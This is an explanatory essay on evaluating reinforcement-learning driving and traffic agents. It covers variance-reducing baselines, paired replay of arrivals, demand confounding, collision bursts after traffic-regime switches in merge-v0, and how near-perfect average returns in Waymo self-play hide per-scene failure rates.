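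The action probabilities always add up to 1, so their total does not change with $\theta$. The baseline therefore changes individual updates but not their average.

The new baseline helps more when the inputs vary more. Mao and colleagues give the example of a walker that moves one step forward or back while a random push also moves it. If the pushes have variance $\sigma^2$ and later rewards have a discount factor $\gamma$, working out the example shows that the baseline divides the variance of the first update by $1+\sigma^2/\gamma^2$. For $\gamma$ close to 1, this halves the variance when the pushes are typically as large as the walker's steps and removes about 99% of it when they are typically ten times as large.

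In the two-server task, the input-dependent baseline reduced the variance of the updates 50-fold, and the resulting policy earned 33% more reward in tests. In a harder ten-server version and in a video-streaming task, the gain was 25 to 33%. Simulated robots facing disturbances such as random wind earned between 25% more and three times as much. The tests in these later tasks used 100 input sequences that had not occurred in training.

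Learning the baseline was the difficult part. A network that read the whole input sequence brought little improvement. Repeating each sequence several times worked better, either with ten fixed sequences and a separate baseline network for each, or with one network that adapted to every new sequence after a few runs. Repeating arrivals is easy in a traffic simulator but impossible on real roads. All the tasks had a single learner, so they provide no direct evidence about several cars learning at once.

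### Exogenous inputs since 2018

Later researchers have studied exogenous decision processes, which *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) describes as a subclass of the processes that Mao and colleagues defined. That paper evaluates policies by running them on stored historical data. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) uses "hindsight" values, each the expected return for one fixed sequence of inputs. Averaging these values over all sequences gives the ordinary expected return.

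Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, prove that separating the inputs from the part of the world an agent controls can make learning much faster. Their agent is given the effects of its actions on the part it controls, and only has to learn how the inputs behave. It can learn this by observation because its actions don't affect the inputs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term in their bound on the reward lost during learning depends on the number of input states, not on the number of actions or controllable states. A car learning to drive on a busy road has much less information about the effects of its actions.

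In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) build the baseline from alternative versions of the same episode. They keep the random events fixed, let the policy choose again, and compare the returns. If a simulator can't replay the events, a learned model predicts how the recorded episode would have changed. The method works best when luck affects all actions about equally. With four versions of each episode, the variance is provably lower than with four independent simulations if the standard deviation due to luck is at least 3.8 times that due to the interaction between luck and actions.

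The test used a browser game in which a dinosaur must avoid randomly generated obstacles. Over 15 training runs, the collision rate per obstacle averaged 3.29% with the method, with a standard deviation of 0.36 points between runs, and 7.31% with independent simulations, with a standard deviation of 14.21 points. The larger spread suggests that a few of the runs with independent simulations failed badly. For instance, 14 runs near 3.6% and one near 59% would produce almost exactly that average and spread. If so, the method mainly prevented occasional severe failures and improved most runs only slightly.

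Kim and colleagues also trained many agents at once in a simpler task, where each agent's reward depended on all the agents' choices. Each agent treated the others' choices as part of the randomness in its reward. This is valid because the agents all chose once, at the same time, so none could react to the others. Cars on a road do react to each other, so holding the other cars' actions fixed would miss part of the effect of a car's own action.

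### Replaying the same arrivals

The same idea can help an experimenter find out whether driving improved between two points in training. The experimenter saves the policies of all the cars at both points, switches off learning, and runs both sets on the same list of arrivals. The list should give each vehicle's scheduled time, lane, destination, initial speed and, for simulated humans, driving style. For arrival sequence $j$, the paired difference is

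$$D_j=R_j^{\text{new}}-R_j^{\text{old}}$$

where $R_j$ is the average return of all the cars. With $n$ sequences, the estimated improvement is the mean of the $D_j$, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$.

Suppose the old policies score 112, 95, 120 and 101 on four sequences, and the new ones score 114, 98, 121 and 104. The average rises by 2.25. Treating the eight scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 7.6, so the rise could easily be luck. The paired differences are 2, 3, 1 and 3, and their average has a standard error of only 0.5. Four sequences are too few for a firm conclusion, but the example shows why matched comparisons need fewer sequences.

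Matching helps some measures more than others. In Sharma's economic simulation, matched runs of one pair of tax systems had a correlation of 0.92 for income per head, but only 0.68 for wealth inequality. Crashes may well correlate less than returns, because a small difference in timing can decide whether two cars touch.

For crashes, the experimenter can count the sequences in which only one of the two sets of policies had a crash. Suppose that over 1,000 sequences, both sets had a crash in 5, only the old policies did in 20, and only the new ones did in 8. If the two sets were equally safe, the 28 sequences with different outcomes should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

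An average over all sequences can still hide the traffic conditions in which a policy fails, so it makes sense to also report results by demand level. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares learned traffic signals with a conventional system at the measured traffic volume, 10% below it and 5% above it. Travel times rose with volume under both systems, but the learned signals did better at all three levels. Testing the learned signals only in the lightest traffic and the conventional system only in the heaviest would have exaggerated the learned signals' advantage.

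*A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2026) trains traffic signals more often on the demand patterns they handle worst. In a simulation of Monaco, this retraining shortened queues under one algorithm by 74% in the worst case and 75% on average. The method keeps updating the choice of patterns because the worst one can change as the signals improve, so a test that tracks only the pattern that was hardest at the start could miss a new weakness. Grouping whole episodes by average demand can also miss crashes that happen just after a sudden change in traffic.

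### A curve that rises because demand fell

Experimenters sometimes have only the training records and cannot rerun the policies. In an invented example, the cars' driving never changes, but their average return depends on how many vehicles arrive per hour, and light traffic becomes more common later in training.

| Vehicles per hour | Average return | Crashes per 1,000 cars | Share of early episodes | Share of late episodes |
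|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 130 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 900 | 115 | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,200 | 100 | 10 | 50% | 20% |

The early average is

$$0.2\times130+0.3\times115+0.5\times100=110.5$$

and the late average is

$$0.5\times130+0.3\times115+0.2\times100=119.5$$

The curve rises by 9 points although the driving does not improve. The crash rate also drops, from 6.1 to 3.4 per 1,000 cars, when each episode gets equal weight in the average. Counting crashes separately from reward therefore does not protect against mistaking a change in traffic for better driving.

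Comparing episodes with the same demand shows that driving has not changed, since returns and crash rates are identical in each row. To get a single number, the experimenter can weight the late results by the early share of episodes at each demand level, which gives 110.5 again. Suppose driving also gets worse and lowers returns by 2 points at every demand level. The plotted average still rises from 110.5 to 117.5, but the late average weighted by the early shares is 108.5, which correctly shows the 2-point loss.

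When demand varies continuously, a regression can do the same job:

$$R_j=a+b\,q_j+c\,L_j+\text{error}$$

Here $R_j$ is the average return in episode $j$, $q_j$ is the number of vehicles scheduled to arrive per hour, and $L_j$ is 1 for late episodes and 0 for early ones. The coefficient $c$ is the change in return from early to late episodes at equal demand. In the example, $b=-0.05$, because every 100 extra vehicles an hour lower the return by 5 points, and $c=0$. If driving gets worse as described, $c=-2$.

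Regression only works if early and late episodes overlap in demand. If all the early traffic was heavy and all the late traffic light, we would have to extrapolate to estimate how the late policies perform in heavy traffic. A straight line also fits badly near a bottleneck's capacity, where a few extra vehicles can trigger a sudden drop in flow. Episodes with the same hourly total may also differ in difficulty, because 20 cars arriving in a bunch are harder to handle than 20 evenly spaced ones. Replaying the arrivals avoids all three problems, so regression is best kept for old records.

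### When the agents influence demand

All these corrections assume that the cars or signals do not affect the demand that the experimenter adjusts for, but inside a road network they often do. In *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Koohy, Stein and colleagues tested 11 reward functions in a simulation of Ingolstadt where each signalled intersection had its own learner. At normal traffic levels, seven of the rewards beat a common commercial controller. Those based on average speed did not, although earlier researchers had found them best for a single intersection. Koohy and colleagues suspect that the learners could not identify the cause of their low rewards, because signals upstream controlled the traffic they received.

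Cars arriving at a downstream intersection look like outside demand there, but within the network as a whole they are partly a result of the learned policies. This is especially clear when a queue spills back and blocks the previous intersection, because cars there cannot cross even when the road they want to take is empty.

Suppose the same cars are scheduled to arrive under the old and new policies. The old policies leave an average of 60 cars queuing, while the new ones clear the intersection faster and leave 40. If each queuing car lowers the return by one point, the average return rises from 100 to 120, and the whole gain comes from the new policies. But an experimenter who treats queue length as "traffic conditions" and adjusts for it will find no improvement, because the regression attributes all 20 points to the shorter queues, which the policies caused.

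The mistake can also make a harmful policy look harmless. Cars that stop just inside the network can keep others from entering, as they did in the motorway experiments of Cui and colleagues. If the experimenter then adjusts for the number of vehicles that entered, the blockage will look like light demand. The experimenter should adjust for scheduled arrivals instead.

Input-dependent baselines fail for the same reason. If actions influence later arrivals, the baseline no longer has the same expected value for every action, and its contribution becomes

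$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\Big[\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid\omega)\;\mathbb{E}\big[b(\omega,z)\mid\omega,a\big]\Big]$$

which is generally not zero. Imagine a signal that can hold cars back or release them. Holding them leads to light traffic downstream and a return of 110, while releasing them leads to heavy traffic and a return of 100. A baseline that knows the later traffic predicts 110 in one case and 100 in the other. Subtracting it leaves zero both times, so the algorithm never learns that holding the cars was better.

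Whether an input is exogenous is often a matter of degree. Maran and colleagues give the example of a reservoir whose operator chooses how much water to release and treats the net inflow as outside the operator's control. Strictly speaking, releasing water affects the net inflow, because it changes the water level and therefore evaporation. They argue that the assumption is still reasonable if the reservoir has nearly vertical walls and loses little water to evaporation compared with what its rivers bring in.

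In a traffic simulator, an experimenter can easily check whether the policies affect traffic flow by running both sets of policies on the same scheduled arrivals and comparing how many vehicles reach each intersection, and when. If the counts or times differ, the policies influence that flow, and the experimenter should not adjust for it. Moving the edge of the simulation further out helps because queues are then less likely to reach it.

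The traffic simulator SUMO can introduce a related error because, as Koohy and colleagues warn, its trip data omits vehicles that have not arrived by the end of a run. If 70 cars finish in two minutes each and 30 remain stuck, the average trip appears to take two minutes. A better policy that gets all 100 cars through, with some delays, can look worse. Koohy and colleagues increased traffic by only 50% in their second experiment partly to limit this problem. Running the simulation until every scheduled car has arrived would avoid it, unless the network is completely jammed.

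Over months, drivers may also change their routes or departure times in response to how automated cars behave. A recorded list of arrivals cannot capture this, so a study of the long-term effect on a city would have to simulate those choices too.

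## Highway merging when traffic conditions switch

Traffic can also change abruptly, and a car may drive dangerously until it adapts. Several 2026 experiments examined this on merge-v0, a small task in the traffic simulator highway-env. Only one car learns and the other drivers follow fixed rules, so any non-stationarity comes from outside conditions rather than co-learning.

Farama's official documentation, *Merge*, describes a learning car that is already on the motorway and has to make room for traffic from the ramp. The car makes one decision per second. By default it meets three cars on the motorway and one on the ramp, and the episode ends when it crashes or passes the 370-metre mark. Reaching that mark takes roughly 12 to 17 decisions at speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second.

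In Farama's published code, each step earns a reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and a crash lowers that step's reward by 0.56. Without the penalty for slow ramp traffic, a car that stays in the right-hand lane at full speed earns about 12 points in 12 steps. At the lowest speed, it earns 0.89 per step but takes 17 steps, for a total of 15. Slow driving can therefore raise the return just by making the episode longer.

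### More switching, more collisions

In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Tomashevskiy switches traffic at random between regimes that differ in density, aggressiveness and sensor noise. The regime is fixed within each episode. After the episode, it stays the same with probability $p_{\text{stay}}$ and otherwise changes to another. A regime lasts $1/(1-p_{\text{stay}})$ episodes on average, which is 20 episodes at 0.95 and two at 0.5.

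The experiment used three random seeds and two learning algorithms. DQN estimates the return of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate, while PPO adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Each algorithm ran with and without a safety filter, which forecasts the traffic conditions, simulates possible actions and blocks those likely to leave too little distance to other cars. If no action passes, the car falls back on a cautious one, such as braking in its lane. The table gives the results for DQN.

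| Stay probability | Collision rate, no filter | Collision rate, filter | Reward, no filter | Reward, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.55% | 0.21% | 15.35 | 15.93 |
| 0.95 | 9.34% | 0.12% | 14.52 | 13.71 |
| 0.85 | 9.90% | 0.74% | 13.86 | 13.93 |
| 0.70 | 18.83% | 0.20% | 11.21 | 12.56 |
| 0.50 | 19.12% | 0.95% | 8.98 | 8.79 |

Without the filter, DQN's collision rate more than tripled between no switching and a stay probability of 0.5, and PPO's rose from 5.44% to 16.56%. Reward fell too, so a reward curve would have shown that something was wrong. But reward fell just as much with the filter, when there were hardly any crashes, so crashes explain little of the decline. At a stay probability of 0.5, the unfiltered DQN car crashed 20 times as often as the filtered one but earned slightly more reward.

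Across all ten comparisons, the filter reduced collisions by 92 to 99%, while the change in reward ranged from −6% to +16%. Reward rose in eight of them. If Tomashevskiy kept the default reward function, part of that gain may come from longer episodes, since a car that brakes or avoids a crash keeps collecting reward.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, May 2026) reports a much larger loss of reward from safety limits on the same task. Over 30 runs from ten seeds, an unrestricted car averaged 177.56 points and 165.10 unsafe time steps. Fixed safety limits reduced these averages to 119.48 points and 4.76 unsafe steps, and limits that adapted to the traffic reduced them to 109.70 points and 1.55 unsafe steps. Choosing between the three by reward would therefore have selected the most dangerous car.

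Whether switching itself caused the extra collisions is less certain. At a stay probability of 1, the traffic remains in one regime, and if that regime was easy, some of the later rise in collisions reflects harder traffic. A cleaner test would use the same set of episodes twice, once sorted into long blocks of similar traffic and once shuffled.

In another experiment from May, the collision rate did not rise steadily with non-stationarity and was lowest when traffic changed most. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, reports collision rates for unfiltered DQN on merge-v0 of 10.0% in constant traffic and 12.3%, 19.9% and 2.5% under mild, average and high non-stationarity. Tomashevskiy lists short training and a limited number of seeds among the study's limitations, and either could explain the erratic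 pattern.

The September paper's summary gives average collision rates on merge-v0 of 14.76% without the filter and 1.88% with it, but its detailed results average 11.76% and 0.34%. The summary lists the latter two figures under a different road layout, so somebody probably mixed up the rows.

### Aligning the average to the switch

None of these averages shows when the unsafe driving happened. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and traffic conditions switch at the start and again halfway through. One car drives unsafely in five of the ten steps after each switch and safely otherwise, so ten steps, or 1% of the episode, are unsafe. Another car drives unsafely in 1% of steps, but at random times. If a safe step earns one point and an unsafe step earns nothing, both cars have a return of about 990.

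The experimenter can separate them by lining up the records at each switch and averaging over the steps that follow.

| Steps counted after each switch | Unsafe steps, first car | Unsafe steps, second car |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | 5% | 1% |
| 500 | 1% | 1% |

With $K$ switches at times $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K$, and $v_t=1$ if step $t$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, the aligned average is

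$$h(d)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_{\tau_k+d}$$

where $d$ is the number of steps since the switch. The recovery time is the value of $d$ at which $h$ returns to its normal level and stays there. For the first car, it is ten steps. If another switch comes before the car has recovered, the experimenter learns only that recovery takes longer than the gap between the switches.

This method needs many switches, because an estimate of $h(d)=0.5$ from 20 switches still has a standard error of 0.11. It also needs accurate switch times. If the recorded times were 20 steps late, the ten-step window would miss every unsafe step. Detecting the switches from the returns is too slow, since even the faster detectors that Saberi Khomami and Vassileva tested took about a hundred episodes to react.

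In a simulator, the experimenter can choose when traffic conditions switch. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) recommends comparing a trained agent's results after a planned change with those of a control group run with the same random seeds but without the change.

Bursts of unsafe behaviour do occur after isolated changes. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a sequence of tasks that changed every two million steps. The arm had to avoid tipping over a coffee mug. Under CPO, an algorithm designed to respect safety limits, violations spiked when the task changed from closing a tap to pressing a button, and again when the button task came back, although the rule about the mug never changed.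 A method that also protected what the network had learned from earlier tasks avoided the spikes but completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 85% for CPO.

Reward can also recover at different speeds. In *Reward Inflation* (2026), researchers trained a simulated robot to run forwards for a million steps and then rewarded it for running backwards. Over eight runs per method, robots trained with the paper's technique earned more reward during the next 200,000 steps than those trained with the comparison method, but the two methods performed similarly later. The final returns alone would not have shown this difference. *When Experience Helps or Hinders* (2026) therefore reports costs and timeouts during adaptation separately from the robots' final performance.

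### Early, peak and tail violations

In July 2026, Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, applied aligned averages to merge-v0. The study counted a step as a violation if the car collided or came too close to another vehicle, and used three measures:

- *EarlyViol* is the share of violations in the 1,000 steps that begin at a switch, averaged over all switches.
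- *PeakRisk* is the highest share in any 1,000 consecutive steps.
- *TailViol* is the share between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a switch, again averaged over switches.

The safety mechanism predicts how much the traffic will change and compares this with changes the car has recovered from before. If the predicted change is too large, one variant lowers the reward for risky actions during training, another blocks those actions, and a third does both. Every version used DQN, ten seeds and 20,000 training steps, which is only about 1,200 to 1,700 episodes at 12 to 17 decisions per episode.

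| Version | EarlyViol | PeakRisk | TailViol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90% ± 0.69 | 8.40% ± 0.39 | 6.98% ± 0.54 |
| Penalty only | 5.60% ± 2.18 | 4.15% ± 2.67 | 5.98% ± 0.54 |
| Blocking only | 5.10% ± 1.18 | 3.35% ± 1.67 | 3.08% ± 0.64 |
| Both | 4.40% ± 1.03 | 5.35% ± 0.98 | 4.02% ± 0.31 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Using both mechanisms gave the lowest early rate, 36% below the plain DQN car's, while blocking alone gave the lowest peak and tail rates. The early rate with both mechanisms was 0.7 percentage points lower than with blocking alone, which could easily be chance. Blocking alone has a clearer advantage in the tail.

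However, the early rate is a poor measure of recovery, because here the traffic could switch at every time step instead of between episodes. At the stay probability of 0.5 used for the table, a regime lasts two steps on average, so a 1,000-step window contains about 500 switches. Nearly every training step therefore falls in the early windows of hundreds of switches and the tail windows of hundreds of others. This brings both measures close to the average over all of training, which explains why they are nearly equal, at 6.90% and 6.98%, for the car without a safety mechanism. Even at 0.99, the highest stay probability in the study, each early window would contain about ten switches. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows can contain further switches and do not measure recovery from an isolated switch.

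More seriously, the peak column is inconsistent with the early rates. Each early window is a stretch of 1,000 consecutive steps, so the average over those windows cannot exceed the highest share in any such stretch. Yet the early rate is higher than the peak for the penalty alone (5.60% against 4.15%) and for blocking alone (5.10% against 3.35%). Windows cut short by the end of training are too few to explain gaps this large. The calculation must have differed from the published definitions, and until the discrepancy is resolved, there is little reason to trust the ranking by peak risk.

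Tomashevskiy also plotted the violation rate against the time since the latest switch. This plot avoids the overlap, but at a stay probability of 0.5, only about one regime in a thousand lasts longer than ten steps. The curves are spiky, and the improvement appears in only part of the period after a switch. The study does not report task reward, so it cannot show whether a reward curve would have hidden the violations.

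The four merge-v0 studies each have a single author, listed as Tim, Timothy or Timofey Tomashevskiy of McMaster University. These are almost certainly the same person, and the studies may well share code. All four found that filtering actions makes the car safer, but they don't independently confirm each other. Coursey and colleagues provide better evidence of bursts after a change, although they studied robots instead of traffic and used only five seeds.

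### Would learning drivers have the same effect?

More aggressive drivers have the same immediate effect on the car whether the traffic regime switched or the drivers learned to behave that way. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2022) splits the change in an agent's state transitions into a part caused by other agents' updates and a part caused by its own. In merge-v0, regime switches take the place of the other agents' updates. Averaging would dilute a short burst of violations equally, whichever caused the change.

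The size of the effect may be quite different, because learners usually change a little at a time. A theorem in *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* shows that small changes can still add up. Suppose a car meets seven others, and each one's chance of yielding falls from 99% to 98%. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one fails to yield rises from 6.8% to 13.2%. No single update would look like a switch, so the experimenter would have no obvious moment at which to align the average.

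The traffic regimes in merge-v0 switch regardless of how the car drives, but drivers that are also learning react to it. They might push in more often once the car has learned to brake for them. The car would then have to adapt again, and might never settle into a period that counts as recovery. Forecasting would probably be harder too, because Tomashevskiy's filters rely on predictable transitions between regimes, and learning drivers may never return to their earlier policies.

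The closest evidence comes from a cooperative cooking game in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024). An agent that had learned to adapt to unfamiliar partners had a success rate of 43.5% when its partners were replaced after five of ten episodes, compared with 55.3% when they stayed the same. Two other methods reached only about 12% with the replacement. But the partners changed all at once and were not learning during the test, so the result is better evidence about sudden changes than about co-learning.

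To test how other drivers' learning affects a car, an experimenter could save the policies of seven cars at several points in training. The eighth car would drive among these seven while they used one saved set of policies, then switched to a later set at a known time step. In a control run with matched traffic, the seven cars would keep the first set. If the eighth car's policy stays frozen, the extra collisions after the switch, compared with the control run, measure the immediate harm from the others' learning. Letting the eighth car learn would measure how long it takes to recover. Repeating the test with all eight cars learning after the switch would show whether their reactions to one another prolong the recovery.

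## Ten thousand recorded traffic scenes: a near-perfect average with scattered crashes

Only one car learns in merge-v0, but *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) trained up to 64 cars at a time. It used scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second recordings of real traffic from the self-driving car company Waymo. The simulator puts each car where it was at the start of the recording, and its goal is the spot the real car had reached by the end. All cars follow the same policy, which picks one of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering ten times a second. There are no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

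The team wanted simulated drivers for testing self-driving cars. If such a driver crashes for no reason, an engineer has to work out whether the car under test was to blame. The engineer therefore cares about how often a whole scene runs without a mistake.

At each step, a car receives the reward

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{goal reached}]-0.75\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}]-0.75\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{off the road}]$$

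A car that comes within 2 metres of its goal earns 1 point and disappears from the scene. A collision subtracts 0.75 but doesn't end the episode, so a car that collides once and still arrives gets a return of 0.25. A car that never moves gets 0, so driving earns more than staying put even when one collision is certain, provided the car still arrives.

Harsher penalties could teach the cars not to move, as Knox and colleagues warned. Cornelisse and colleagues see this danger mainly early in training, when cars crash far more often than they arrive.

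### An average return of 0.992

After training for about a day on a single graphics processor, the team tested the policy on 10,000 new scenes. On average, 99.81% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided, 0.31% left the road, and 0.14% ran out of time without doing either. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because a car can collide and still arrive.) With one penalty per car for each kind of event, and no discounting, these rates imply an average return of

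$$0.9981-0.75\times0.0044-0.75\times0.0031=0.9925$$

Doubling the collision rate would lower this by 0.0033, to 0.9892.

The real average may be slightly lower, because a car that repeatedly collides or touches the road edge can receive several penalties. In a later version of the paper, Cornelisse and colleagues mark the training curve's range over the last four hours as 0.981 to 0.984. That curve leaves out cars that start at their goals, and the published rates for the remaining cars imply an average of 0.986. Repeated penalties could explain the gap, as could the random actions that cars take while they are still learning.

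### One failed scene in eleven

The results of the same test look much worse when counted by scene. In 896 of the 10,000 scenes, at least one car collided, left the road or missed its goal. The first version of the paper also gives a count of 862 in its discussion, without explaining the difference. The May 2025 revision gives only 896. With either count, between 8 and 9% of scenes had a failure, and almost all of these had just one.

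A small rate per car becomes a sizeable rate per scene because every car is another chance for something to go wrong. If each of $n$ cars fails with probability $f$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure is

$$P(\text{failed scene})=1-(1-f)^n$$

Adding up the test rates for collisions, leaving the road and running out of time gives $f=0.89\%$, or slightly less if some cars did more than one of these.

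| Cars in the scene | Scenes with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 4.4% |
| 11 | 9.4% |
| 33 | 25.5% |
| 64 | 43.6% |

The paper does not say how many cars the test scenes contained. Its training data held about 4.2 million controllable cars in 129,000 scenes, or 33 per scene. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested about 113,000 agents in 10,000 Waymo scenes, or 11 per scene. A count of 11 fits the observed 9% well. With 33 cars per scene, failures would have to be concentrated in far fewer scenes than chance would produce, which is hard to reconcile with one failure per failed scene.

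Independence is only an approximation. If every collision involves two learning cars, as in one variant of the eight-car example, the prediction for 11 cars drops from 9.4% to about 7%.

According to the formula, the failure rate per car would have to fall to 0.09%, about a tenth of its current value, for only 1% of 11-car scenes to fail. An engineer would then have one-ninth as many spoiled tests, but the average return would rise only from 0.992 to 0.999.

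Cornelisse and colleagues make a similar point about other people's simulated drivers, writing that if one scene in ten contains unintended behaviour, it takes a lot of time to tell real problems from artefacts. Their own policy shows unintended behaviour in close to one scene in ten.

They also found a correlation of 0.01, within the failed scenes, between the share of cars that collided and the share that left the road, which they read as a sign that errors are spread out. But if nearly every failed scene has only one failure, a scene with a collision will rarely also have a car off the road, and the correlation should be clearly negative. A value near zero suggests either that some failures cluster or that the calculation also included scenes without failures.

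### Which cars count

For the headline figures, the team calculated the percentage of cars that collided in each scene, then averaged those percentages. This gives a car in a small scene more weight than a car in a large one. Suppose one of two cars collides in one scene and one of ten in another. The average over scenes is 30%, but only two of the 12 cars, or 17%, collided.

Cornelisse and colleagues disclose this, and for the training scenes they also report rates for all cars pooled. A footnote gives another set of rates that excludes cars starting within 2 metres of their goals. These cars are mostly parked and only have to stay where they are.

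| Method, training scenes | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Implied average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over scenes | 99.84% | 0.38% | 0.26% | 0.994 |
| All cars pooled | 99.72% | 0.26% | 0.35% | 0.993 |
| Only cars that have to drive | 99.40% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.986 |

Pooling lowers the collision rate but raises the off-road rate, so the collision rate must have been higher in scenes with few cars and the off-road rate higher in scenes with many.

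Leaving out the parked cars makes a bigger difference, roughly doubling the pooled rates of collisions, off-road driving and missed goals. If parked cars never fail and don't affect the others, the three increases imply that between 42 and 53% of all cars started at their goals. A policy that never moved would then reach about half of all goals without any collisions.

The team included these cars because a well-known Waymo benchmark for simulated drivers also counts them, but they call the resulting figures over-optimistic.

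Removing cars when they reach their goals also affects the results. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPACER* that the scene gets easier as cars disappear. The removal rule also rewards haste. As the shared policy improves during training, cars arrive sooner and the road empties earlier, so some of the fall in collisions may come from lighter traffic. To measure how much, an experimenter could keep finished cars in the scene while evaluating a frozen policy, or report collisions per minute driven alongside the number of cars still present.

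### What the smoothed curves can show

Cornelisse and colleagues smoothed all their training curves with a rolling window of 250 steps. If a step here means one round of data collection, the window covers 131 million car-steps, or about an hour and a half of the 24-hour run. A collision rate that tripled for ten minutes would then appear on the smoothed curve as a rise of about a fifth.

Smoothing is still useful because the program drew a new set of 800 training scenes every 2 million steps, so the raw curve could jump when the new scenes were harder. A window of this length averages over about 65 sets, which removes most of that variation from the curve, along with any short failures.

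The plot's scale also affects how visible a change in collisions is. The axis for average reward runs from about 0.80 to 1.00. If the collision rate of the moving cars doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the reward curve would drop by a fiftieth of the plot's height, while the separate collision curve would rise by roughly a fifth of its own plot's height.

The team added enlarged insets with logarithmic axes to show the last four hours. On such an axis, a fall in the collision rate from 1% to 0.5% takes up as much space as a fall from 10% to 5%, which suits rates close to zero. But the average return lies between 0.981 and 0.984, where a logarithmic axis is practically the same as an ordinary one, so only the enlargement helps. Plotting 1 minus the average return would make better use of the logarithmic axis.

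### Roundabouts, crowds and goals behind the car

Cornelisse and colleagues examined the worst 0.5% of test scenes for each kind of failure, about 50 scenes per kind. Cars left the road most often on unusual or tight layouts, such as roundabouts, sharp corners, narrow lane entries and parking lots, and long vehicles had particular trouble there. Collisions happened mostly at intersections, on fast highways and in crowded scenes where one car has to let another pass. Distant goals made both problems worse, because cars tried to squeeze through gaps to arrive within nine seconds.

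Roundabouts accounted for 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates. The paper calls this a large fraction, and it probably is, but we can't tell how much more dangerous roundabouts are without knowing their share of the whole dataset. Ranking scenes by percentage also favours small scenes, where a single collision raises the rate more.

The average is even less informative about situations that are rare in the data. Only 0.73% of cars in the training set made a U-turn and 1.13% drove in reverse, mostly to pull out of a parking space. The team took 13 test scenes with 27 cars, all of which had reached their goals without a mistake, and moved the goals behind the cars. The share of goals reached fell to 53.5%, while 10.0% of cars collided and 6.7% left the road. By the formula used earlier, average return dropped from 1 to about 0.41.

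If one car in a thousand had such a goal in the ordinary test, the overall share of goals reached would fall by less than 0.05 percentage points. Fifteen minutes of further training on the 13 altered scenes raised the success rate to 100%. The cars practised on those same scenes, so this result shows that the policy can learn the manoeuvre quickly, but not that it can turn around in other scenes.

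### A crash every half hour

Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that their cars crash about once every 30 minutes. The figure is easy to reproduce from the collision rate of the cars that have to drive:

$$\frac{9\ \text{seconds}}{0.005}=1{,}800\ \text{seconds}$$

This assumes that each car drives for the full nine seconds, but most arrive earlier and disappear. In a later study on the same dataset, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), cars trained by self-play alone finished after 3.8 seconds on average. If the 2025 cars were as quick, they crashed about once every 13 minutes of actual driving.

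The revised paper also reports roughly one crash every 10 kilometres, and contrasts this with Gigaflow, a larger self-play project whose cars drove at least 100,000 kilometres between crashes. For human drivers in San Francisco, Cornelisse and colleagues cite one crash per 24,800 kilometres. The simulator counts every touch between two cars, including scrapes that a human driver might never report, so the true gap is probably smaller. It is still very large, even though the policy's average return is within 1% of the maximum.

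### Collision rates since 2025

Later teams have trained new policies on the same dataset and tested them on 10,000 held-out scenes in which one policy drives everybody.

| Year and training method | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, self-play | 0.44% | 0.31% |
| June 2026, self-play | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| June 2026, self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| June 2026, self-play with 30 hours of human driving | 0.0% | 0.3% |
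| October 2026, self-play | 1.92% | 0.87% |
| October 2026, self-play with agents that seek out weaknesses | 2.25% | 1.13% |

Collision rates for policies trained without human data have not obviously improved since 2025. The rows are hard to compare because the studies used different simulators and controlled different sets of road users. In the June study, for example, the policy also controlled pedestrians and cyclists. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, and in those the human data clearly helped. The June team trained a network to imitate human driving, then penalised the self-play policy for straying too far from it.

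Even with the best of these policies, at least one agent would leave the road in about 3% of scenes, assuming each scene has 11 agents and each agent has a 0.3% chance of leaving the road.

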